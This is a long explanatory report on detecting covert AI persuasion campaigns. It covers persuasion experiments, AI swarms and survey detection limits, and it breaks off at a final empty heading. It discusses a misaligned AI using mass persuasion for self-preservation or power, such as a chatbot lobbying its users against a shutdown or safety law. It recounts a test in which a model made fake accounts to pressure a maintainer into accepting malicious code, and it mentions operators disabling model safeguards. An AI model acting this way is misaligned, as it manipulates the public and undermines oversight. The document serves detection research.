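# Detecting covert AI persuasion campaigns through shifts in public opinion

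## What is a covert AI persuasion campaign, and why look for it in public opinion?

A covert AI persuasion campaign is a sustained effort that relies on AI to change many people's attitudes and hides its source or purpose. It is a new form of influence operation, which is an organized attempt, usually by a state or a hired firm, to sway an audience through deception. These operations used to need large staffs, but software can now write the posts, run the accounts and answer the replies. In principle, an AI system could also start a campaign for its own reasons.

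Several methods might give warning of a campaign. Pollsters ask people what they think, platforms and AI companies hunt for fake accounts, and researchers map which accounts act together and follow stories as they spread. A successful campaign would be hard for any of them to detect because it would look a lot like ordinary changes of opinion, which happen constantly and often for good reasons.

### Persuasion, manipulation and organic change

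Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses this broad definition and defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. For example, a neighbor who wants a speed bump is using rational persuasion if he shows you the street's accident figures, but manipulation if he makes up a story about an injured child. This kind of manipulation is called deception, because the neighbor deliberately causes a false belief.

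Rational persuasion is harder to tell apart from manipulation when every fact is true, as when the neighbor shows you only the two worst years. Akbulut and colleagues require transparent goals for rational persuasion, so accurate statements made for a hidden aim can still fail the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influencing people toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Fact-checkers will therefore not catch a campaign whose posts are all accurate, even though its hidden source makes it covert.

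The word "deliberately" presumes a mind with purposes, which an AI system may not have. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a definition that avoids this problem by counting a system's outputs as deceptive if they are false or lead others to false beliefs, regardless of intent. But this definition does not distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

Coordination and inauthenticity are separate too. Fifty parents who agree to email the school board on the same evening are coordinating legitimately. A restaurant owner who posts one glowing review as an imaginary customer is inauthentic but not coordinating with anyone. In coordinated inauthentic behavior, accounts work together and mislead others about who they are or who runs them.

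An organic trend is a change in opinion produced by events, experience and open debate, without a covert campaign as a material cause. For example, support for higher levees might rise in a town after a flood. If a construction firm also planted twenty fake residents in the town's online group, the trend would still be organic unless those accounts caused a meaningful part of the rise.

### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

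The familiar threat is people who use AI to persuade. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind fake journalists and a front think tank. Other operators have delegated more of the work to AI. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel released hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In these crude campaigns, the agents opened fake accounts on several platforms, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messaging. US officials told the newspaper that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants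 that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

A less crude version has a name. An AI swarm is a group of AI-run personas with lasting identities that pursue a shared aim and adapt to responses. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, give the fuller definition. The agents in a malicious swarm:

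- keep persistent identities and memory;
- coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses;
- operate with minimal human oversight;
- can deploy across platforms.

The agents in the Times report worked across platforms with little human help, but they would count as a swarm only if their personas also lasted and learned. Schroeder and colleagues contrast swarms with older coordinated inauthentic behavior, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to push content up a platform's rankings. A swarm could test many small variations of a message, keep the most effective ones and stay active in a community for months. It could also plant the same view in groups that normally disagree, so that members of each think a consensus has formed. The article presents these harms as conditional,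 and they depend heavily on what platforms reward.

The other threat model involves a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might use persuasion to gain power and resources or to ensure its survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) credits many writers with the argument that these help with almost any goal. The paper notes that a system far cleverer than people could spread copies of itself through the internet or simply persuade people to leave it plugged in. On a larger scale, it might seek allies who argue its case, permissions such as access to money or critical networks, or political cover, meaning enough public sympathy to make governments reluctant to restrict it. For example, a companion chatbot with millions of users could tell each of them that a proposed safety law would destroy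 it.

An AI has already attempted covert persuasion on a small scale. During a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though no real-world harm resulted (AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) analyzes how an AI could talk staff at AI companies into decisions that weaken human control, and leaves persuasion of the mass public to social scientists.

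Some of the danger falls between the two threat models. In *Persuasion Tools*, a self-described speculative essay, Kokotajlo (2020) considers what happens if the tools for persuading people get better, even without a scheming AI. Kokotajlo expects slow progress and improving defenses, and therefore a modest decline in how well societies reason together. On this view, even a modest decline would matter, because a society that reasons worse is slower to notice and fix problems with AI.

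A general reason to doubt that these campaigns work well is that strangers have always tried to persuade people, and anyone who gave in to every stranger would have fared badly. However, friends and partners do change each other's views over months of conversation. A chatbot can spend that much time with each citizen, which no propaganda office could ever do. Experiments are needed to measure how far AI moves opinion in practice, and their results vary a good deal with the setting.

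Nearly all the evidence on mass persuasion comes from campaigns run by people, and only some of it applies to a misaligned AI. Fake accounts leave similar traces whoever controls them. But human operations also have payrolls, contractors and progress reports to managers, and their employees sometimes talk to journalists. An AI acting alone might leave no evidence of this kind. If it already serves millions of users, it might not need fake accounts either.

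### From message to action

For a campaign to succeed, someone or something must produce and distribute content, people must see it, some of them must believe it, and some of those must act on it. Different tools detect different steps.

| Link | Who or what can observe it | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Content is produced | AI companies that monitor the use of their own models | Freely downloadable models running on the operator's machines |
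| Content is distributed | Platforms searching for fake accounts; researchers mapping networks and tracking narratives | Private messages and chatbot answers |
| People see it | Platforms' viewing records; volunteers who share their browsing data | Whether anyone paid attention |
| People believe it | Surveys and experiments | In a survey, the cause of the change |
| People act on it | Votes, petitions, letters to legislators | The reason behind the act |

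Researchers in this field often use two survey designs. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new sample the same question each time, which shows whether public opinion has changed. In a panel survey, they ask the same people repeatedly, which also shows whose opinions changed. To identify the cause, researchers using either design also need some record of who saw what, which a private company usually holds.

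Schroeder (2026) argues in *IO Factory* that researchers should study the whole chain, because nobody can identify a swarm-style campaign from isolated messages. Schroeder built a simulated platform that logs planning, posting, exposure and changes in belief for up to 100,000 artificial agents. Inside the simulation, an analyst can trace a shift in belief back to the posts that preceded it. But the experimenter configured the beliefs as variables, so the result shows what complete records would make possible and provides little evidence about how real people would respond.

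Real campaigns can also spread in ways that span the table's categories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how, before the November 2026 US midterm elections, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate nominee. Voters who got the falsehoods from these tools did so without encountering a fake account. Planted stories also spread through genuine accounts when people who believe them pass them on.

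### A late sign of persuasion, perhaps an early sign of a bid for power

By the time a survey shows a shift in opinion, the first four links have already held. The shift is therefore a late warning of persuasion, much as a rise in hospital admissions is a late warning of an infection.

An AI or a company that seeks power by using public pressure to block a safety law needs sympathy first, then votes in a legislature, and then time for the decision to take effect. An unexplained swing in opinion on whether AI systems should have legal rights, or whether governments may shut them down, could therefore appear months before governments make any concession. Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any visible takeover. By that standard, a poll result comes early enough to be useful only if officials can still refuse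 the concession.

Looking for a campaign in public opinion works only when the AI system must change mass opinion to gain power. A system that needs to persuade only one engineer or minister will not show up in a poll. A campaign can also get the political benefit without changing what the public thinks. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who tracked 11 fabricated Russian stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill argues that policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion and respond to it. Surveys still help indirectly in such cases, because a gap between what people post and what they tell pollsters is a clue to the campaign.

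### Why false alarms are hard to avoid

Pollsters interview only a sample of the population, so their results vary with who happens to be chosen. This variation is called sampling error. If exactly half a country supports a policy, about 19 in 20 polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people will show support within roughly three points of 50%. Two such polls a month apart can easily differ by two or three points even when nobody has changed their mind.

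Tracking more questions produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitoring group tracks 200 attitudes every month and flags any change so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. Even if no attitude has really changed, the group should expect about ten flags a month. The 5% is a false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts, channels or trends that a detector wrongly flags.

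How reliable a flag is also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything examined. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a covert network, and a detector flags 90% of the covert accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 900 covert accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. If 100,000 of the accounts were covert, about ten flags in eleven would be right. Flagged shifts in public opinion are harder to interpret than either example, because nobody knows what fraction of such shifts covert campaigns have caused.

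### Coordination, concealment and effect

Showing that a covert campaign moved opinion requires showing that it was coordinated, that it was covert, and that it changed minds. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A trade union's letter-writing drive is coordinated and may change minds, but it isn't covert, because the union signs its name. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake American accounts on Twitter around the 2016 US election, was both coordinated and covert. Schroeder and colleagues note that only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, so the lack of a detectable effect on opinions doesn't mean the operation failed completely.

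Laboratory research gives another reason to assess a campaign's methods separately from its effects. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed. An investigator who proves that a network used underhand methods therefore still needs evidence that they had an effect.

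Schroeder and colleagues concentrate on the first two questions. They want platforms to look for statistically unusual coordination and doubtful provenance instead of judging whether posts are true. They concede that malicious coordination is hard to tell from genuine grassroots activity, which often comes in bursts. They propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, nongovernmental organizations and multilateral institutions. It would standardize evidence, give vetted researchers protected access to data, and combine technical signals with journalism, civil-society reports and whistleblower accounts. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border cases and publish its verified findings. The article does not list opinion surveys among the observatory's inputs, so under this plan someone else would have to find out whether a campaign had changed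 people's opinions.

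## How far can AI move public opinion?

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a persuasive AI often shifts people's views by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift fades within months, and few people outside experiments have such conversations. A covert campaign that depended on them would therefore probably move a country's average opinion by a small fraction of a point. A campaign could reach more people through a chatbot they already use every day, but an eight-week field experiment that tested this found a very small effect.

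### Experiments with recruited participants

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a political statement, have an AI argue for it with a randomly chosen group, and then ask everyone again. A control group has a neutral conversation or none. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error is the effect of the persuasion.

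The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people's agreement with the AI's position was 9.4 points higher than the control group's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would raise agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Reading a 200-word message from an AI also shifted opinions, but a conversation with the same model was 41% to 52% more effective.

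The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion about 2.3 points more than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Operators would not need the most advanced models to shift opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely downloadable model draft several replies, and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger OpenAI model.

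Opinions of well-known politicians moved less. In *Nature* the same month, Lin and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale of support. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations seldom changed how these Americans planned to vote, and that 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved about 10 points when the bot argued for the candidate they liked less. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. It again reached double digits on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure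 on psychedelic drugs.

AI systems can now persuade people better than expert humans can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

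AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), UK adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathized, so a campaign could produce many signatures while barely changing average opinion. For a misaligned AI, mobilizing its existing sympathizers might be an easier way to gain political cover than winning new ones.

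### Points on a scale and percentages of people

Some of these results describe movement along a scale, and others describe how many people changed sides. Imagine 100 people who rate a policy from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as support. If all 100 move from 70 to 72, the average rises by 2 points and nobody changes sides. If four people move from 25 to 75 and the rest don't change their ratings, the average also rises by 2 points, but support grows by four percentage points.

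The 9.4 points in the *Science* study are an average shift on a rating scale, so they do not mean that 9.4% of people switched sides. Vargiu and Nai note that political ads shift vote choices by less than one percentage point, but that figure measures votes, so it is not directly comparable to a 2-to-3-point change in how warmly people rate a candidate.

In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, a conversation with an AI raised the share in favor by about 20 percentage points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Their earlier work with older models had found no consistent difference between chatbots and campaign ads, which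 suggests that newer models are more persuasive.

Researchers can't use a fixed rule to convert one kind of result into the other, because the conversion depends on how many people start near the dividing line. A contested policy has more of these people than a famous candidate does.

### How much of the effect lasts

Several teams contacted their participants again later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included a follow-up after five weeks. The debater study had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months.

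| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* study | 9.4 scale points on average | 36–42% of the effect remained after one month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2–3 scale points | About a third remained after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration policy | About 13 percentage points of people | About 5 points after five weeks |
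| Hackenburg and colleagues, debater study | 12.9 scale points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

Probably about a third of the effect survives the first month, and about a seventh survived in the longest follow-up. The remaining 1.9 points are uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but they are evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. By then, the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In a separate part of the study, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

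### From one person to a population

A simple formula turns these results into an estimate for a whole population:

shift in average opinion = share of people reached × average effect on each × share of the effect that persists

If a campaign gets 5% of a country's adults into a persuasive conversation, moves each of them 10 points, and a third of the effect lasts, the national average shifts by 0.05 × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points. If a weaker campaign reaches 50% of adults and moves each by only 2 points, but the full effect lasts, the average shifts by 0.5 × 2 × 1, or 1 point. The second campaign is a fifth as persuasive per person but shifts the average about six times as much. The shift is in the same units as the effect per person, whether those are scale points or percentages of people.

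The formula leaves out people who are persuaded by friends whom the campaign has convinced. It also leaves out opposing campaigns. If a rival campaign reaches as many people and is equally persuasive in the other direction, the net shift is zero.

Experiments usually don't measure how many people a chatbot would reach, because they recruit participants to have the conversation. Chen and colleagues instead ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering $1 for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers calculated that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 lasting changes of mind (0.04% of the audience).

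A real campaign had almost the same response rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000 replied. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at another texting firm gives higher figures, saying that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Even at those rates, at most 2% of recipients have a long conversation.

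Fake accounts on social media can reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation, but each post persuades less than a conversation does. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, survey participants who were told to read a persuasive message from an older AI model moved about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video ad's survey effect would remain if the ad ran on YouTube, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. If the same 14% applied to posts, a campaign that reached 30% of adults with a message worth 3 points in a survey would move the average by 0.3 × 3 × 0.14, or about 0.13 points, before any of the effect faded.

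### A field experiment on hidden persuasion

Most experiments so far have presented people directly with an AI's arguments. The closest test of covert persuasion is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

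Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

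A plausible reason for the gap is that concealment makes an AI less persuasive. In the debater study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A chatbot that has to wait for someone to mention taxes, and then avoid sounding like a campaigner, cannot make nearly as many. This would limit a misaligned AI as much as a human operator.

Reach, though, is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that already has users. If half a country used one assistant, and it produced a lasting 1 percentage point shift in those users' support for a policy, national support would change by half a point. That is more than twenty times the effect the Meta advertisement would have if it reached half the country's adults. The experiment covered only one policy, and it had the chatbot oppose each person's existing view. An AI might shift opinion more on subjects that come up more often, such as AI itself,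 or by concentrating on users with no firm view.

### Why real effects could be smaller

Inattention is the strongest reason to expect AI to be less persuasive outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their most persuasive conditions, text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid. Experiments also usually present one argument and measure its effect immediately, whereas a voter who hears the case for a policy may hear the case against it the next day.

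Suspicion also weakens AI's persuasive effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT argue against common misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, suggests that participants who know they are in a scientific study may see the AI as more neutral than they otherwise would. A campaign that journalists had exposed would lose that appearance of neutrality.

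Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use AI that argues better than expert humans, so if this skill carried over to real life, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are. This is a good argument against very large effects, but a weaker one against the shifts of a tenth of a point that the calculations above suggest, because ordinary polls would miss them.

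### Why they could be larger

Most of these experiments may understate the effect of covert persuasion in one respect, because the participants knew what the AI was trying to do. Nature Asia (2025) notes that this was true of the election experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge using 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had proved persuasive on them before. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Hiding that the chatbot is an AI seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot claiming to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI.

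Repetition could also offset decay. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and a third of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect just after each conversation then approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 15 points, and falls to 5 before the next one. If half survived each month, the peak would approach 20 points. This assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because the people who are easiest to persuade will already have moved. Kalla's eight weeks of repeated exposure also had very little effect, although those arguments were much less intensive.

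People might also trust a chatbot more the longer they use it. Participants in the debater study were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

The last possibility is social proof, the tendency to believe something because others seem to believe it. An AI swarm could create this impression in a way that a conversation with one chatbot cannot. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, argue that the main danger may be networks of accounts that create the appearance of widespread agreement, even if each message is only modestly persuasive. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects continuous campaigns whose personas last from one election to the next. These predictions are reasonable, but neither article measures how far such a campaign would move public opinion.

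Researchers would struggle to run that experiment ethically. In one attempt, covert AI agents posted comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The experiment ended early, and critics called it unauthorized. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the agents' tactics, but Akbulut and colleagues found that an AI's tactics poorly predict how many people it persuades.

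### Simulated societies

Some researchers avoid the ethical problem by replacing human participants with AI models. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) created 200 artificial forum users with opinions based on the histories of real Reddit users. They then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the majority view, and let both groups post for 50 rounds.

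The results varied widely by topic. Opposition to capitalism among the artificial users ended at 35%, compared with 2% in a run without the added agents. Opposition to abortion ended at 20%, compared with 7.5%, and opposition to feminism ended at 0.5%, compared with zero. On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. When 80 agents were removed after 10 rounds, opinion mostly returned to where it would have been without them. When they were removed at round 30, opposition stayed 5.5 points higher than it would have been.

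*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines second-hand persuasion, which the reach formula leaves out. It simulates one AI agent trying to change the beliefs of other agents and tracks how its influence spreads or dies out as the agents keep talking.

These findings describe how language models respond to each other. The artificial users read what the simulation shows them and never get bored or log off, and researchers infer their beliefs from what they write. Language models also tend to go along with what they have just read, which could make them easier to sway than people. The simulations are more useful for suggesting what to test, such as whether a campaign needs a minimum number of accounts before it has any effect.

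The ratio of agents to users also matters when judging the threat. Forty agents among 200 users is one for every five. Matching that ratio would take only 40 fake accounts in a local group with 200 active members, but 10 million in a country with 50 million social media users, which would be very hard to hide.

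## What size of change can surveys detect?

Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people, each with a fresh sample, will usually miss a change in public support smaller than about six percentage points. Questioning the same 1,000 people twice lowers the limit to about three points, and the largest panels can in principle detect changes of less than one point. The experiments so far suggest that a covert AI persuasion campaign would move national opinion by a fraction of a point, so nearly all existing surveys would miss it. Larger samples would help, but they don't fix several other kinds of error, and AI agents can now fill in online surveys.

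### How two surveys measure a change

A pollster might want to know whether support for a law letting governments shut down AI systems changed between March and June. In a repeated cross-section, the pollster questions 1,000 randomly chosen people in March and a different 1,000 in June. If 500 support the law in March and 530 in June, the estimated change is 3 percentage points. But the June sample may have included more supporters only by chance.

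In a panel survey, the pollster interviews the March group again. Suppose 65 of them have switched to supporting the law and 35 have switched to opposing it. Support has again risen from 500 to 530, but the 900 people who gave the same answer twice did not contribute to the change. If each of the 100 switchers had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur less than 1% of the time.

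The panel also shows who switched. If most of the 65 use the same chatbot or belong to the same online groups, investigators can examine those first. This is only a lead, because people who use the same chatbot may also be close in age or follow the same news source, and either could explain the switch.

A panel can even reveal changes that cancel out. If 150 people switch to supporting the law and 150 switch to opposing it, total support stays the same, so surveys of fresh samples would show no change. In an evenly divided country, a campaign that argued against each person's existing view, as Kalla's hidden chatbot did, would push people in both directions.

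However, panels cost more than repeated cross-sections and take considerable effort to maintain (Lipps 2021, *Panel surveys*). Lipps also warns that researchers may need three or more waves (rounds of interviews) before the data are usable. A panel meant to detect a campaign would therefore have to be running well before the campaign began.

### The minimum detectable change

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth because of sampling error. For the change between two fresh samples, it is

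√(2p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people who support the policy and n is the number of people in each wave. The variance of a single poll, which is its standard error squared, is p(1−p)/n. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, which is where the 2 comes from.

For a panel, the standard error of the change is

√(2p(1−p)(1−r)/n)

where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. If nobody ever switched, r would be 1. If the first answer revealed nothing about the second, r would be 0, and the panel would be no more precise than two fresh samples. The formula shrinks as r rises because lasting differences between people appear in both waves and disappear when the pollster subtracts one from the other.

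With 1,000 people per wave and p at 0.5, the standard error of the change is 2.2 points for fresh samples and 1.0 point for a panel with r at 0.8. With those values of p and r, one person in ten gives a different answer the second time, as in the example above.

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true shift that a survey is likely to detect, here with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. To keep false alarms at 5%, the pollster reports a change only if the measured change exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that size, the pollster would miss it half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. A true change 0.84 standard errors larger would be detected 80% of the time.

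The table gives the minimum detectable change in percentage points, assuming p = 0.5 and r = 0.8. The last two columns account for weighting.

| People per wave | Fresh samples | Panel | Fresh samples, weighted | Panel, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

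Pollsters correct unbalanced samples by weighting. If too few young men respond, the pollster counts each young man's answer more heavily, which makes the result depend more on a few people. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) says that the standard errors of some leading polls should be 30% larger to account for weighting. A poll of 1,000 people is then only as precise as a perfectly random sample of about 590. Many polling organizations leave this increase out of the margins of error they publish.

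Surveying ten times as many people cuts the standard error only to about a third of what it was. Detecting a half-point shift, as in the earlier example of an assistant used by half a country, would take about 157,000 people per wave with a fresh sample each time, or about 31,000 in a panel, before accounting for weighting.

Small groups are much harder to monitor than whole countries. A national poll of 1,000 people includes only about 100 from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The smallest detectable change in that group is about 20 points if each poll uses a fresh sample, and about 9 if the same panel is interviewed each time. A campaign aimed at one region or profession could therefore have a large effect on its target without showing up in a national poll.

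The panel's advantage also depends on the question, because people answer less consistently on subjects they have hardly thought about. If r is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the minimum detectable change for a panel of 1,000 rises from 2.8 points to 4.4. A campaign may also change opinion most on these subjects, since in the experiments AI moved opinion further on an obscure ballot measure than on famous candidates.

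A half-point shift in opinion is equally hard to detect whether a foreign government, a company or a misaligned AI caused it.

### Errors that larger samples do not cure

The formulas cover only sampling error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured total error by comparing 4,221 polls, taken in the three weeks before 608 US state-level elections, with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most published margins implied. The standard formula's 95% margins of error should include the true result 95% of the time, but they did so for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

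Polls of the same election also tended to be wrong in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest this happens because different pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and make similar guesses about who will vote. Averaging many polls does not remove this shared error.

Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by adding their squares:

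total error = √(standard error² + bias²)

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes that pollsters publish a margin based on this total. Suppose a poll has a bias of 2 points. Its total error is about 2.5 points with 1,000 respondents and about 2.1 with 10,000. No sample size will bring it below 2. Doubling the published margin is therefore a poor general rule. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about total error, made this criticism and added that small, careful surveys often have less total error than very large samples of volunteers. Andrew Gelman, who worked on the 2018 study, replied that he agreed with the criticism.

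Measuring a change in opinion is easier in one respect than measuring its level, because a constant bias cancels when the pollster subtracts one wave from another. A poll that always overstates support by 2 points will still measure a rise or fall correctly. If the bias changes between waves, however, the measured change will be wrong.

A change in who agrees to be interviewed can look like a change in opinion. Suppose a country is evenly split on the shutdown law, and 10% of each side normally agrees to be interviewed. After a week of bad news for the law's opponents, only 9% of them agree. The next poll will find 52.6% in favor, although nobody has changed their mind. With two fresh samples of 10,000, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 5,000 comparisons, so the pollster would confidently report a shift that never happened. A panel, which interviews the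 same people repeatedly, largely avoids this error because those who answered both times would give the same answers.

Nonresponse has become a bigger concern as fewer people agree to take part in surveys. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, report that the response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. For the American National Election Studies, it fell from 70% to 33%. Telephone polls average under 10%. Low response rates bias results when the people who refuse hold different views from those who answer, as they often do. The 2024 election study's estimate of the presidential vote was off by about 5.7 points, partly because Trump supporters were less willing to take part, and weighting did not fully correct for this.

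Panels also lose members, which can hide a campaign. If a campaign convinces people that institutions are corrupt, some of them may stop answering surveys, leaving fewer people in the panel whose views changed.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can also change them. Someone asked about AI law every month may start reading about it and form opinions that most citizens don't have. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* describes influential earlier work, which found that asking a question both before and after an experimental treatment greatly improved precision without biasing the result. That result is reassuring for short experiments but less so for a panel that runs for years. Pollsters can check for the problem by asking a fresh sample the same questions and comparing the answers.

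Finally, the questions and the way they are asked have to stay the same. A new wording, a different order or a move from face-to-face interviews to the web can change people's answers even when their opinions haven't changed. The election study added web interviews in 2012 and the General Social Survey did so in 2021. Druckman and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with only the face-to-face interviews, and found the same general trends. The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same. People who said in 2021 that they trusted "AI" were picturing very different products from the ones they use now.

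### Questions that nobody asked

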